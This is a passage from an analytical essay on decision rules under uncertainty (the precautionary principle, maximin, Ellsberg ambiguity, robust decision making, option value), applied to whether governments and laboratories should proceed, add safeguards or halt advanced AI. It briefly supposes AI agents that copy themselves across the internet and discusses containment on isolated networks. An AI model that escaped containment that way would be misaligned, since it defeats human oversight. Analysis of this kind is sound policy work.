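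Someone might still choose the gamble, so the argument needs another premise. Taleb and colleagues say that ruin lasts forever, which makes the harm infinite, and that no finite gain can balance even a small chance of infinite harm. But a 1 per cent chance and a 50 per cent chance of infinite harm are both infinitely bad on average, so this calculation gives no reason to prefer the first. Civilisation would also not last forever anyway, so its loss would be immense rather than infinite. A better premise is that keeping the chance of ruin low comes before all other aims.

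But a technology that adds one risk of ruin may reduce another. An advanced AI might, for example, help stop an engineered pandemic. Taleb and colleagues would rather remove the activity that creates a threat than add a new intervention, which they say is "almost guaranteed" to have unforeseen consequences. On this view, building one superintelligence to guard against others would be a mistake.

The argument also assumes that the risk keeps coming back. If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, humanity's chance of surviving it forever would be about 98 per cent. The ruin argument is therefore much stronger if advanced AI is a series of gambles, with a new one each time a laboratory trains a more capable model, than if it is a single dangerous period after which people know how to control it.

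Taleb and colleagues limit their rule to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary costs and benefits, because an accident stays fairly local, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because their genes can spread everywhere. By that test, a chess program needs no special rule, but an agent that can copy itself across the internet is more like a modified crop. Whether the rule applies to a system may also depend on where its owner runs it. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that keep failures local, which for AI would include isolated test networks.

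They also argue that doubt about scientific models should make people more careful, which is the opposite of what Cowen concluded. Suppose planners' best guess is that a technology will score +10 on a scale of benefit, and a score below −10 means ruin. If the possible scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of ruin is about one in 30,000. If the planners then find that they know less than they thought, and the standard deviation is really 10, the chance rises to about one in 44, even though their best guess is still +10.

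However, this works only for people whose best guess is on the safe side of the line. If the best guess is −20, the same increase in uncertainty lowers the chance of ruin from 98 to 84 per cent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are in this position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a worldwide halt because they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Anyone who expects this should become less worried on learning that the future is hard to predict.

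### When the worst cases dominate

A second argument for caution concerns how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger. Suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any year. The table shows the average yearly deaths from larger disasters if each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster either 20 times or 5 times rarer.

| People killed | Average deaths a year, if 20 times rarer | Average deaths a year, if 5 times rarer |
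|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 400 |
| 10 million | 6 | 1,600 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 6,400 |

In the first case, a planner can ignore the largest disasters and still get nearly the right total. In the second, most of the expected deaths come from disasters that have probably never happened. The second column of deaths comes from a distribution with a very fat tail, meaning that disasters become rarer only slowly as they get larger.

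The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that people should assign a higher probability to extreme events when they are unsure how widely outcomes vary. They have to estimate that variation from a limited record that contains few extremes, and allowing for errors in the estimate turns a thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed one. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) combined this with the assumption that extra income becomes ever more valuable as people approach destitution. He proved what he called the dismal theorem, that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption can then grow without limit, however much data people collect, unless something limits how bad the worst case can be.

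To get a usable answer, Weitzman set a limit based on how much people would pay to avoid death. Studies of ordinary risks suggest that people value their own lives at very roughly a hundred times their yearly consumption. If people value the survival of civilisation at a thousand times their yearly consumption, his formula implies they should give up 83 per cent of that consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of civilisation ending. At a hundred times, they should give up 33 per cent. Nobody knows which number to use, so the theorem gives a reason to take the worst cases seriously but doesn't determine how much to spend on them. Weitzman admitted this, and asked whether his "generalized precautionary principle" might "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

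William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem rests on two strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version. Let c be consumption, let α measure how strongly people dislike risk (with α above 1), and suppose that the probability of ending up near c shrinks in proportion to c^k as c approaches zero. A smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite whenever

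2 + k − α > 0

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the left side is 1, so the loss is finite even though the tail is fat. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, it is −0.5, and the loss is infinite. The theorem therefore applies only with a very fat tail or a very strong dislike of risk. It also assumes that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus points out that if this were true, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of impact, and no society behaves like that.

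Nordhaus adds that a fat tail matters to a decision only if the decision can change the tail. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, considering them would not help us choose a policy. For AI, this counts against one country halting development if its rivals would continue, and in favour of containment methods that every laboratory could adopt.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, though in 2009 he thought climate change was by far the most worrying. He also thought that modified crops were far less dangerous, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and the wild plants that survived would probably outcompete the modified ones. Taleb and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same history, saying that wild plants are safe because slow, local selection tested them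 and that engineered crops skip this test. Both sides agree that ruin matters most, but their dispute is about biology, so applying even a rule for unknown dangers requires knowledge of the particular technology.

### When every option is risky

Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that the strong principle gives no guidance because it forbids everything. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, he defines the strong version as one that reverses the burden of proof and isn't limited to serious or irreversible threats. Banning a new drug may leave patients to die, and banning nuclear power may lead to more coal smoke, so a regulator who must avoid every risk can neither ban these things nor allow them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more than missed gains and fear risks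 that come easily to mind.

The same objection comes up in the debate about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that trying to stop the spread of powerful AI would leave it in the hands of a few companies, making society more fragile if those companies failed. They would rather strengthen institutions to withstand attacks and accidents. People who fear a takeover by machines and people who fear a takeover by one company can both cite the precautionary principle.

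Taleb and colleagues reply that their version of the precautionary principle doesn't cover most risks. People who cross the road risk only their own lives, and others can learn from their mistakes. This is a good answer for roads but helps less with AI, where each side may say that the other's policy risks ruin.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrowed the principle in another way in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He borrowed John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that these bad outcomes must be realistic. For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because a person with an incurable disease may care very much about what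 AI could add, even if a healthy person in a rich country may be content with life as it is.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) gives the most useful reply to the charge that precaution leads to paralysis. Steel requires that a precaution be consistent, meaning that the evidence and level of harm that justify it must not also justify forbidding it. Among consistent precautions, he would choose the one with the lowest cost. A government might want to halt AI training because there is a plausible account of how it could lead to extinction. The halt fails Steel's test if there is an equally plausible account of how a national halt would let a more reckless country take the lead and also end in extinction. Testing models on an isolated network passes, since nobody has given a comparable account of how that could kill everyone, so the rule still allows some precautions.

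The decision theorist Lara Buchak would replace the strong principle with a rule that counts downsides directly. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that it is reasonable to give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. One way is to square the probability of the good outcome. Suppose going ahead with an AI system gives a 95 per cent chance of a future worth 10 and a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth 0. A cautious policy cuts the chance of catastrophe to 1 per cent but lowers the value of the good future to 9.5.

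| | Ordinary average | Average with the good outcome's probability squared |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.95 × 10 = 9.50 | 0.9025 × 10 = 9.03 |
| Cautious policy | 0.99 × 9.5 = 9.41 | 0.9801 × 9.5 = 9.31 |

Going ahead has the higher ordinary average, but caution has the higher weighted average. If caution reduced the value of the good future to 9, however, its weighted score would be 8.82, and going ahead would score higher. Buchak also argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. This applies to people who aren't born yet, because they can't tell us whether they would accept the gamble.

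### What delay costs

Caution can also cause deaths. American patients waited years longer than British ones for several beta blockers, drugs that prevent deaths from heart disease, partly because American regulators demanded more evidence. The patients who died in the meantime were harder to notice than the children harmed by thalidomide. The philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004 to correct this. It protects the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. More thinks that people learn mainly by experimenting, so a rule that requires knowledge before experiments will prevent them from getting it.

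About 62 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would result in about 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. The delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent one death in ten, which still seems very hopeful, the threshold is about 0.08 points.

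The worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. By that estimate, a year's delay would be worthwhile even on the first assumption if it removed a twentieth of the risk. The sceptics put the risk at 0.12 per cent, so a year's delay could not be worthwhile on the first assumption, and on the second it would have to remove nearly two-thirds of the risk. These figures count only people alive today and treat every death alike, though many of those who die each year are old and would have had few years left without such a cure.

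Counting future generations changes the result. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who cares about possible future people should put safety far ahead of speed. Each moment of delay in settling other galaxies loses an immense number of possible lives, but the galaxies will last for billions of years. He therefore calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

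People alive today can't wait that long. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom considered mainly their interests and compared the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Taleb and colleagues criticize a similar argument, saying that defending genetically modified crops by pointing to the danger of famine is like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The surgery comparison leaves out that a patient consents and risks only one life, whereas a laboratory building superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who refused. The roulette comparison, if applied to superintelligence, leaves out that people who refuse the gamble will eventually die anyway.

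### Which fears count

If a large enough harm can outweigh any small probability, anyone can win an argument by inventing a large enough harm. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Whenever Pascal says that the promise is too unlikely, the mugger makes the reward larger. A threat would work in the same way, so a precautionary principle that covers every imaginable catastrophe would require its followers to give in to anyone who threatened a large enough one.

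Taleb and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that by their reasoning we should act as if the Loch Ness monster exists because nobody has proved it doesn't. They answer that even a real monster could harm only people at the lake. This answer doesn't apply to an invented threat to the whole world. For such threats, people need some evidence that the danger is real.

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create particles or black holes that could destroy the Earth. The physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. This answer met their burden of proof. Developers of superhuman AI have no such record, because as far as anyone knows, superhuman intelligence has never arisen in nature.

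People who doubt the danger often ask for a detailed account of how AI could kill everyone. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives three reasons why such an account is hard to provide. If people can already describe a route to disaster, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably make people act to prevent the disaster. And people who think of a workable method have good reason not to publish it. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, said the atomic bomb would never go off, but the bomb depended on physics that was new to his field.

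These are fair explanations for the lack of a detailed scenario, but a crank could use them to defend any fear. As Nielsen also notes, the physicists who warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons made specific claims about which materials would split and how a chain reaction would follow. The case for danger from AI has to rest on more general evidence, such as the Hugging Face breach, the ease of copying software and the fact that resources help with almost any goal. This evidence doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, but it gives reasons to think one is possible, which a mugger's promise does not.

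A real possibility of harm favours caution only if something makes the losses different from the gains. Suppose a new product has an equal chance of doing 100 units of good every year for ten years or 100 units of harm every year for ten years. If nobody can withdraw it, the gains and losses balance. If its owner can withdraw it after one bad year, the average result is a gain of 450 units, so uncertainty is a reason to try it. This is More's case for experimenting, and it covers most software. Uncertainty is a reason to wait when the harm would be permanent and the benefit would still be available later. Relatedly, Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that the precautionary principle is better based on avoiding bad outcomes than on a dislike of unknown probabilities.

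Extinction is the clearest case of permanent harm. Because so many people would die, even the sceptics' estimate of a 0.12 per cent chance would justify spending a lot on safety if the money reduced the risk, though not necessarily halting AI development.

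## How decision rules differ when probabilities are not agreed

Someone can accept that a catastrophe is possible and still not know how much a small or disputed chance of it should count. Since the 1940s, decision theorists have proposed several exact rules for this problem, some of which use no probabilities. The rules are easiest to compare on one example, in which a government is choosing what to do about a powerful new kind of AI that will turn out to be either safe or dangerous. The government can let the laboratories proceed, make them add safeguards such as outside testing and isolated networks, or halt them. The payoffs in this table are invented.

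| | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 80 | −100 |
| Halt | 0 | −60 |

Safeguards reduce the payoff by 20 units if AI is safe, because they slow down useful work. If AI is dangerous, they prevent most of the damage. A halt still has a payoff of −60 in that case, because it doesn't stop everyone. Real governments know less than the one in this example, which knows every payoff but not the probabilities.

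### Four rules that need no forecast

*Maximax* means choosing the option with the best possible result. *Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how far its result falls short of the best option's result in the same state of the world. For example, if AI is dangerous, a halt would have been best, so proceeding has a regret of 940. The *equal-probability rule*, named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, means treating every state as equally likely and choosing the option with the best average result.

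| Rule | What it compares | Proceed | Safeguards | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximax | Best result | 100 | 80 | 0 | Proceed |
| Maximin | Worst result | −1,000 | −100 | −60 | Halt |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret (lowest wins) | 940 | 40 | 100 | Safeguards |
| Equal probabilities | Average result | −450 | −10 | −30 | Safeguards |

So the government could justify any of the three options by picking the right rule, without disputing a single fact.

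Maximax is hard to defend for governments, since it favours proceeding even if danger is almost certain. It suits some investors better, because a shareholder who can lose only the price of the shares has little reason to consider the −1,000. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that gives each option's best result a weight between 0 and 1 and its worst result the remaining weight. In this example, safeguards score highest when the weight on the best result is between 0.33 and 0.98. That range covers most levels of optimism, but the rule provides no way to choose the weight.

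The main objection to maximin is that it ignores likelihood. Even if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was one in a million, maximin would still favour a halt, which gives up about 100 units on average. It also ignores the size of the gains, so raising the payoff of safe AI from 100 to a million would change nothing. Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle uses conditions borrowed from Rawls to restrict maximin to cases where ignoring likelihood and gains does less harm.

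Minimax regret takes gains into account, but its choice depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a lobbyist adds a crash programme with no testing, which would yield 1,050 if AI is safe and −2,000 if it is dangerous. Its largest regret is 1,940, so the rule would never select it. But if AI is safe, the regret for every other option is now measured against 1,050. The largest regret becomes 950 for proceeding, 970 for safeguards and 1,050 for a halt, so the rule switches from safeguards to proceeding, although neither option has changed. Someone could accept this because they think the merit of a choice depends on what else was possible. In politics, though, it would encourage every interest group to add options just to change which of the others is chosen.

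The result of the equal-probability rule depends on how people divide up the possibilities, as Keynes showed with the colours of a book. If officials list accidents, deliberate misuse and loss of control as three separate dangers alongside one safe state, the chance of danger becomes 75 per cent. The average is then −55 for safeguards and −45 for a halt, so the rule selects a halt.

Many people consider this fatal to the rule, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that every plausible rival has the same problem. His proof uses three options and splits state 2 into 2a and 2b, which are alike for options A and B.

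| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Option A yields 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while option B yields 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Nobody has any reason to think one state more likely than the other, so A and B are equally good. If splitting state 2 into 2a and 2b makes no difference, they remain equally good. Option C has the same payoffs as B, but with those in states 1 and 2b swapped, so B and C are equally good too. If adding an option never changes how the others compare, A is then as good as C. But C yields more than A in state 2a and the same in the other states, so C must be better. We must therefore reject one of the assumptions, and Gustafsson would reject the one about splitting.

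Maximin avoids the contradiction only by denying that C is better than A, since both have a worst result of 1. Breaking such ties by comparing the second-worst results would rank C above A, but then splitting a state would change the ranking again, because B beats A once state 2 counts twice. Theorists have tested the rules against conditions like these since Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). Gustafsson's proof defends the equal-probability rule well against its rivals, but it doesn't help a government decide about AI, because it leaves open how to divide the future of AI into states. As he acknowledges, a ranking that depends on an arbitrary division is itself arbitrary.

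### One probability, or a range

If the government can settle on a probability p that AI is dangerous, it can calculate the expected value of each option:

- proceed: 100 − 1,100p
- safeguards: 80 − 180p
- halt: −60p

Proceeding is best when p is below 2.2 per cent, safeguards are best from there up to 67 per cent, and a halt is best above that. The upper threshold is about 30 times the lower one, so people with very different estimates of p can still agree on what to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried participants put p at 20 per cent and Scott Alexander puts it at 33 per cent, and safeguards are best on either estimate. Proceeding is best on the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent.

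However, the sceptics' choice depends on how bad the disaster would be. If proceeding with a dangerous AI scored −100,000 instead of −1,000 and nothing else changed, the lower threshold would fall to 0.02 per cent, and the sceptics would want safeguards too.

A government whose advisers suggest both 0.12 and 20 per cent may have no good reason to settle on either number. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, provide a rule for people who hold a whole set of probabilities. For each option, they find the lowest expected utility that any probability in the set would give, and then they choose the option for which this figure is highest. In symbols, they choose the option f with the highest value of

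min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }

where C is the set of probability distributions, E_P is the average according to one of them, and u measures how good each outcome is. The table applies the rule to four ranges.

| Range for p | Proceed, at worst | Safeguards, at worst | Halt, at worst | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 78 | 76 | −1 | Proceed |
| 0.12% to 20% | −120 | 44 | −12 | Safeguards |
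| 0.12% to 80% | −780 | −64 | −48 | Halt |
| 0% to 100% | −1,000 | −100 | −60 | Halt |

This rule is the same as ordinary expected value when the range of probabilities is a single number, and the same as maximin when the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Unlike maximin, it therefore takes account of evidence about likelihood. It also usually selects one option, whereas the liberal rule that Greaves considered may permit several and leave them incomparable.

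The rule's weakness is that only the top of the range affects the result here, because every option does worse as danger becomes more likely. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent makes no difference. An adviser who wanted a halt would only have to persuade the government to include 70 per cent in the range, without showing that it was a good estimate. The government would need some standard for deciding which probabilities to take seriously, and the rule doesn't supply one.

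### How well the safeguards work

The example so far assumes that safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the damage. If they instead hardly work, and score −900 if AI is dangerous, they beat a halt only when p is below 8.7 per cent and beat proceeding only when p is above 16.7 per cent. They are therefore never the best option. As p rises, the best choice changes directly from proceeding to a halt at about 9.6 per cent.

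| Payoff of safeguards if AI is dangerous | Proceed is best | Safeguards are best | Halt is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | Below 2.2% | 2.2% to 67% | Above 67% |
| −500 | Below 3.8% | 3.8% to 15% | Above 15% |
| −900 | Below 9.6% | Never | Above 9.6% |

Safeguards are worth having at some level of risk unless they prevent less than about a fifth of the damage. But weak safeguards also change the results of the rules that use no forecast. At −900, minimax regret and equal probabilities both switch from safeguards to a halt, which is also the maximin choice, so maximax is the only one of these rules that selects something else.

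If safeguards are strong, an official who thinks the chance of danger is 20 per cent would choose them over a halt, and would still do so if she changed her estimate to 5 or 60 per cent. But if she kept her estimate and learned that the safeguards prevent only half the damage, she would switch to a halt. The effect of safeguards can matter more than the exact probability of danger, so the government might learn more from testing them than from commissioning another forecast. Some arguments that seem to be about the probability of doom may also be about safeguards, since two people who both say 20 per cent will disagree about a halt if only one of them thinks that containment works.

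Little is known about how well safeguards work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, say that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against catastrophic AI risks remains uncertain. They consulted 24 American experts to identify the most promising measures, so their results are informed opinions rather than measurements. Technical safeguards are easier to test, since a laboratory can pay people to attack its isolated network now. But a network that contains today's models might not contain a much more capable one, so even a good test leaves a range of possible payoffs.

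### Ellsberg's urns

Some theorists think a rational person would never need a special rule for disputed probabilities. In 1954 Savage proved that people whose choices satisfy certain axioms behave as if they assigned a single probability to every event and maximised expected utility. Under one axiom, the sure-thing principle, if two options give the same result in some event, changing that shared result should not change which option a person prefers.

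Daniel Ellsberg devised bets that many people answer in ways Savage's theory forbids. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for drawing a specified colour. Most people prefer to draw from the known urn whether the winning colour is red or black. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black would both have to be more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent in each urn.

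Ellsberg's other example tests the sure-thing principle directly. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins under both bets, most would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. This violates the sure-thing principle, because the only change is to add the same prize for yellow to both bets. People seem to prefer bets with known odds, which here are one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow.

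In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) called such situations ambiguous and argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms in them. He tried his bets on leading decision theorists, and after reflection several of them, including Savage, still made choices that violated the axioms.

Ellsberg suggested that these people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, though they don't expect it. His rule takes a weighted average of an option's expected value at the best estimate and its lowest expected value across the range. The more a person trusts the estimate, the more weight it gets. Suppose the government's best estimate of p is 1.5 per cent, it can't rule out 20 per cent, and it gives the estimate 90 per cent of the weight. Under this rule, it should choose as if p were 3.35 per cent and add safeguards, although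 the estimate alone would favour proceeding. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, it would choose as if p were 20 per cent.

Whether aversion to ambiguity is rational is still disputed. The statistician Howard Raiffa argued against it in 1961. In his example, someone with the usual preferences tosses a coin, then bets on red after heads and on black or yellow after tails. This plan has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever colour is drawn from the urn. So does the opposite plan, betting on black after heads and on red or yellow after tails, even though the person prefers both bets in the first plan. Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the problem by adding the coin. That is true, but it doesn't explain why two preferences that seem sensible separately give no advantage when combined.

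Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to absurd behaviour, such as letting irrelevant sunk costs affect decisions or avoiding information. The three-colour urn shows how someone could want to avoid information. Suppose a person prefers betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow, and will hear whether the ball is yellow before she chooses. If it is yellow, she wins either way. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black, and she prefers red. The announcement therefore leads her to the red-or-yellow bet, which she considered worse, so if she foresees this, she would pay not to hear it.

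She could avoid this by committing in advance to the bet on black or yellow, but then she would sometimes have to bet on black when she would rather bet on red. This seems a serious problem for ambiguity aversion as a rule for AI policy, since a laboratory that followed the rule might have a reason to refuse safety tests.

There is also a good argument for using a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. When experts disagree about a probability and nobody can show which of them is right, a government that adopts one expert's number claims to know more than it does. Savage's axioms require its choices to be consistent, but they don't determine which number it should use. A sceptic who always acts on 0.12 per cent and a worrier who always acts on 20 per cent both satisfy them. The dispute affects the government's choice only if its best estimate and the top of its range fall on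 opposite sides of a threshold for action. For example, someone whose best estimate is 20 per cent and whose range runs from 5 to 40 per cent will choose strong safeguards whether they act on the estimate or the top of the range.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a different approach, robust decision making, which begins with the plan instead of the forecast. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the aim is "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". The approach grew out of an argument at RAND about the use of computer models. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands, people who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged the simulations' defenders to predict the war. The defenders refused, saying that the models were for insight.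 From the viewpoint of robust decision making, the challenge was the wrong one, because a model that can't predict a war might still help an admiral decide which ships to take.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out the method as a cycle of four steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans they want to compare, and what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how each plan would perform in a large number of plausible futures.
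3. They search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Everyone weighs the trade-offs, and either adopts a plan or revises it and tests it again.

An early study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, both, and neither. Its model had thirty uncertain inputs, such as future technology costs and how quickly businesses learn about new equipment from one another. The analysts kept only combinations of inputs that could reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and selected 1,611 futures as different from each other as possible. Using both policies had low regret over the widest range of futures and was also best by minimax regret. People who disagreed about future technology could therefore agree on a policy without first agreeing on a forecast.

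The invented AI example can illustrate the method. Suppose nobody knows whether safeguards would score −100, −300, −500, −700 or −900 against a dangerous AI, or whether a halt would score −60, −300, −600 or −900, depending on how many rivals joined it. Combined with the two possibilities for AI itself, these scores give 40 futures. A plan passes in a future if it scores within 50 units of the best option there. Safeguards pass in 31 futures, proceeding in 20 and a halt in 12. In all nine futures where safeguards fail, AI is dangerous and a halt would have worked much better, so the safeguards plan is vulnerable if safeguards are weak and rivals would have joined a halt. The government could revise the plan by preparing a joint halt, to use if tests show that the safeguards fail, and then run the revised plan through the same futures. The revised plan relies on the government discovering the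 failure early enough for a halt to work.

The totals of 31, 20 and 12 are less trustworthy than the description of the failures. Counting futures treats them all as equally likely, so it has the same defect as the equal-probability rule. Adding many more futures with a dangerous AI, weak safeguards and cooperative rivals would eventually put a halt ahead. But the conditions under which safeguards fail don't depend on how many copies of each future the analysts include. The totals also depend on the pass mark. If the government tolerated a loss of only 15 units, safeguards would fail in all 20 safe futures. The method also can't test a plan against a danger that nobody thought to include in the model.

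Several groups borrowed parts of this approach for AI in 2025 and 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises policymakers to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of trying to predict which one is coming, and suggests that planning for inconvenient scenarios often produces tools that help in easier ones. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends robust decision making by name, though he did not run a model. He argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Organisations that can't agree on the probability of a disaster can still tell each other what they would do in one. He proposes a public registry where they would file their responses to set scenarios, so that reviewers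 could find gaps and conflicts before a crisis.

Others have tested plans by running exercises or examining written rules. Rich Girven reports that his team has run 52 sessions of "Day After AGI", a two-hour crisis exercise for officials, researchers and business leaders. The sessions covered nine scenarios, from economic disruption to rogue AI agents. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to shut a system down, but 52 sessions can't cover many combinations of conditions, and the players know that nothing real is at stake. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) examines universities' published rules to find the point at which they no longer work as AI becomes more independent. It considers a hypothetical AI that first assists with a task, then carries it out when asked, and finally acts independently. Because the method tests only documents, it can't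 show whether staff follow the rules or whether the AI is safe.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that such methods suit a rapidly changing world and could repair communication between experts, decision-makers and the public. Their value for AI is still unproven, because nobody seems to have published a full analysis that runs competing AI policies through a model of thousands of futures. One reason is probably the lack of a good model. The climate analysts could discard any version of their model that failed to reproduce fifty years of data, but there is no comparable record of how laboratories, rival governments and dangerous AI systems respond to safeguards or a halt.

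## When waiting to learn more is worth its cost

The government in the invented example had to choose once and live with the result. Real governments and companies can often postpone a decision until they know more. People go without the benefits during the delay, but it can be worthwhile if the decision-makers might learn something that changes their choice and if an early mistake would be permanent.

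### What an open choice is worth

Economists worked out this argument in 1974 for decisions about land. People who leave an old forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it can't be undone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" that a planner who compares only the average benefits of clearing and keeping will clear too much, because clearing also destroys the chance to use whatever people learn later. Claude Henry reached the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect. It applies even to planners who don't mind risk. The *option value* of a choice is what people gain by keeping it open until they know more.

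Suppose a company has a new AI system that has a 0.8 probability of being safe. The payoff from releasing it is 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, so releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. If the company waits one period, every payoff shrinks to 0.9 of its size because it comes later. If testers find out in that time whether the system is safe, the company will release it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 on average. If the testers learn nothing, the company will release it anyway, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18.

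So delay alone lowers the expected value by 2 units, and perfect information adds 54. Waiting can still be worthwhile if the tests are imperfect. If they never reject a safe system and catch a dangerous one with probability s, waiting is worth 18 + 54s, which is more than the 20 units from acting now once s exceeds about 4 per cent.

The case for waiting depends on the harm being permanent. If the company could withdraw a dangerous system after losing 30 units instead of 300, releasing now would be worth 80 − 6 = 74, slightly more than waiting to learn whether the system is dangerous.

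A rival may also release first while the company waits. Suppose this happens with probability q and leaves the company with 15. Waiting is then worth 72 − 57q, which is more than 20 as long as q is below about 0.91. On these numbers, Cowen's point about rivals would justify a rush only if the rival were almost certain to release first. But this limit falls quickly if the tests are weak or coming second is worse. In the last column of the table, coming second is worth −60, on the assumption that the rival's system is just as likely to be dangerous, would harm the company just as much, and would bring the company nothing if safe.

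| Dangerous systems the tests catch | Highest q at which waiting wins, if second place is worth 15 | The same, if second place is worth −60 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| One in ten | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The last column also assumes that releasing now would stop the rival from releasing its own system. If the rival would release it anyway, the company faces that danger whether or not it waits, so the danger is no reason to hurry.

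Some faults appear only in use. If the company can learn only by releasing the system, waiting is worth 18, less than releasing now, so it should release now. A better plan might be to offer the system to a tenth of its customers first. If it is safe, the company gains 10 now and 81 later. If it is dangerous, the company loses 30 and stops. The average is 66.8, nearly as good as waiting for a perfect test. However, this works only if limiting the release to a tenth of the customers also limits the harm to a tenth. An agent that can copy itself across the internet might do all its damage during the trial. The trial would then be worth only 12.8, less than releasing to everyone at once, and the company would need another way to learn whether the system is safe.

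### Waiting can be irreversible too

Delay can also do permanent harm. A company or country that loses its lead may never get it back, and people who die during the delay can't benefit later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists other ways a pause could backfire. If an early pause seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that they need. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so AI may advance in a sudden, more dangerous jump when it ends. Governments may also keep the strong controls they build to enforce a pause, or a brief moratorium may turn into a permanent ban.

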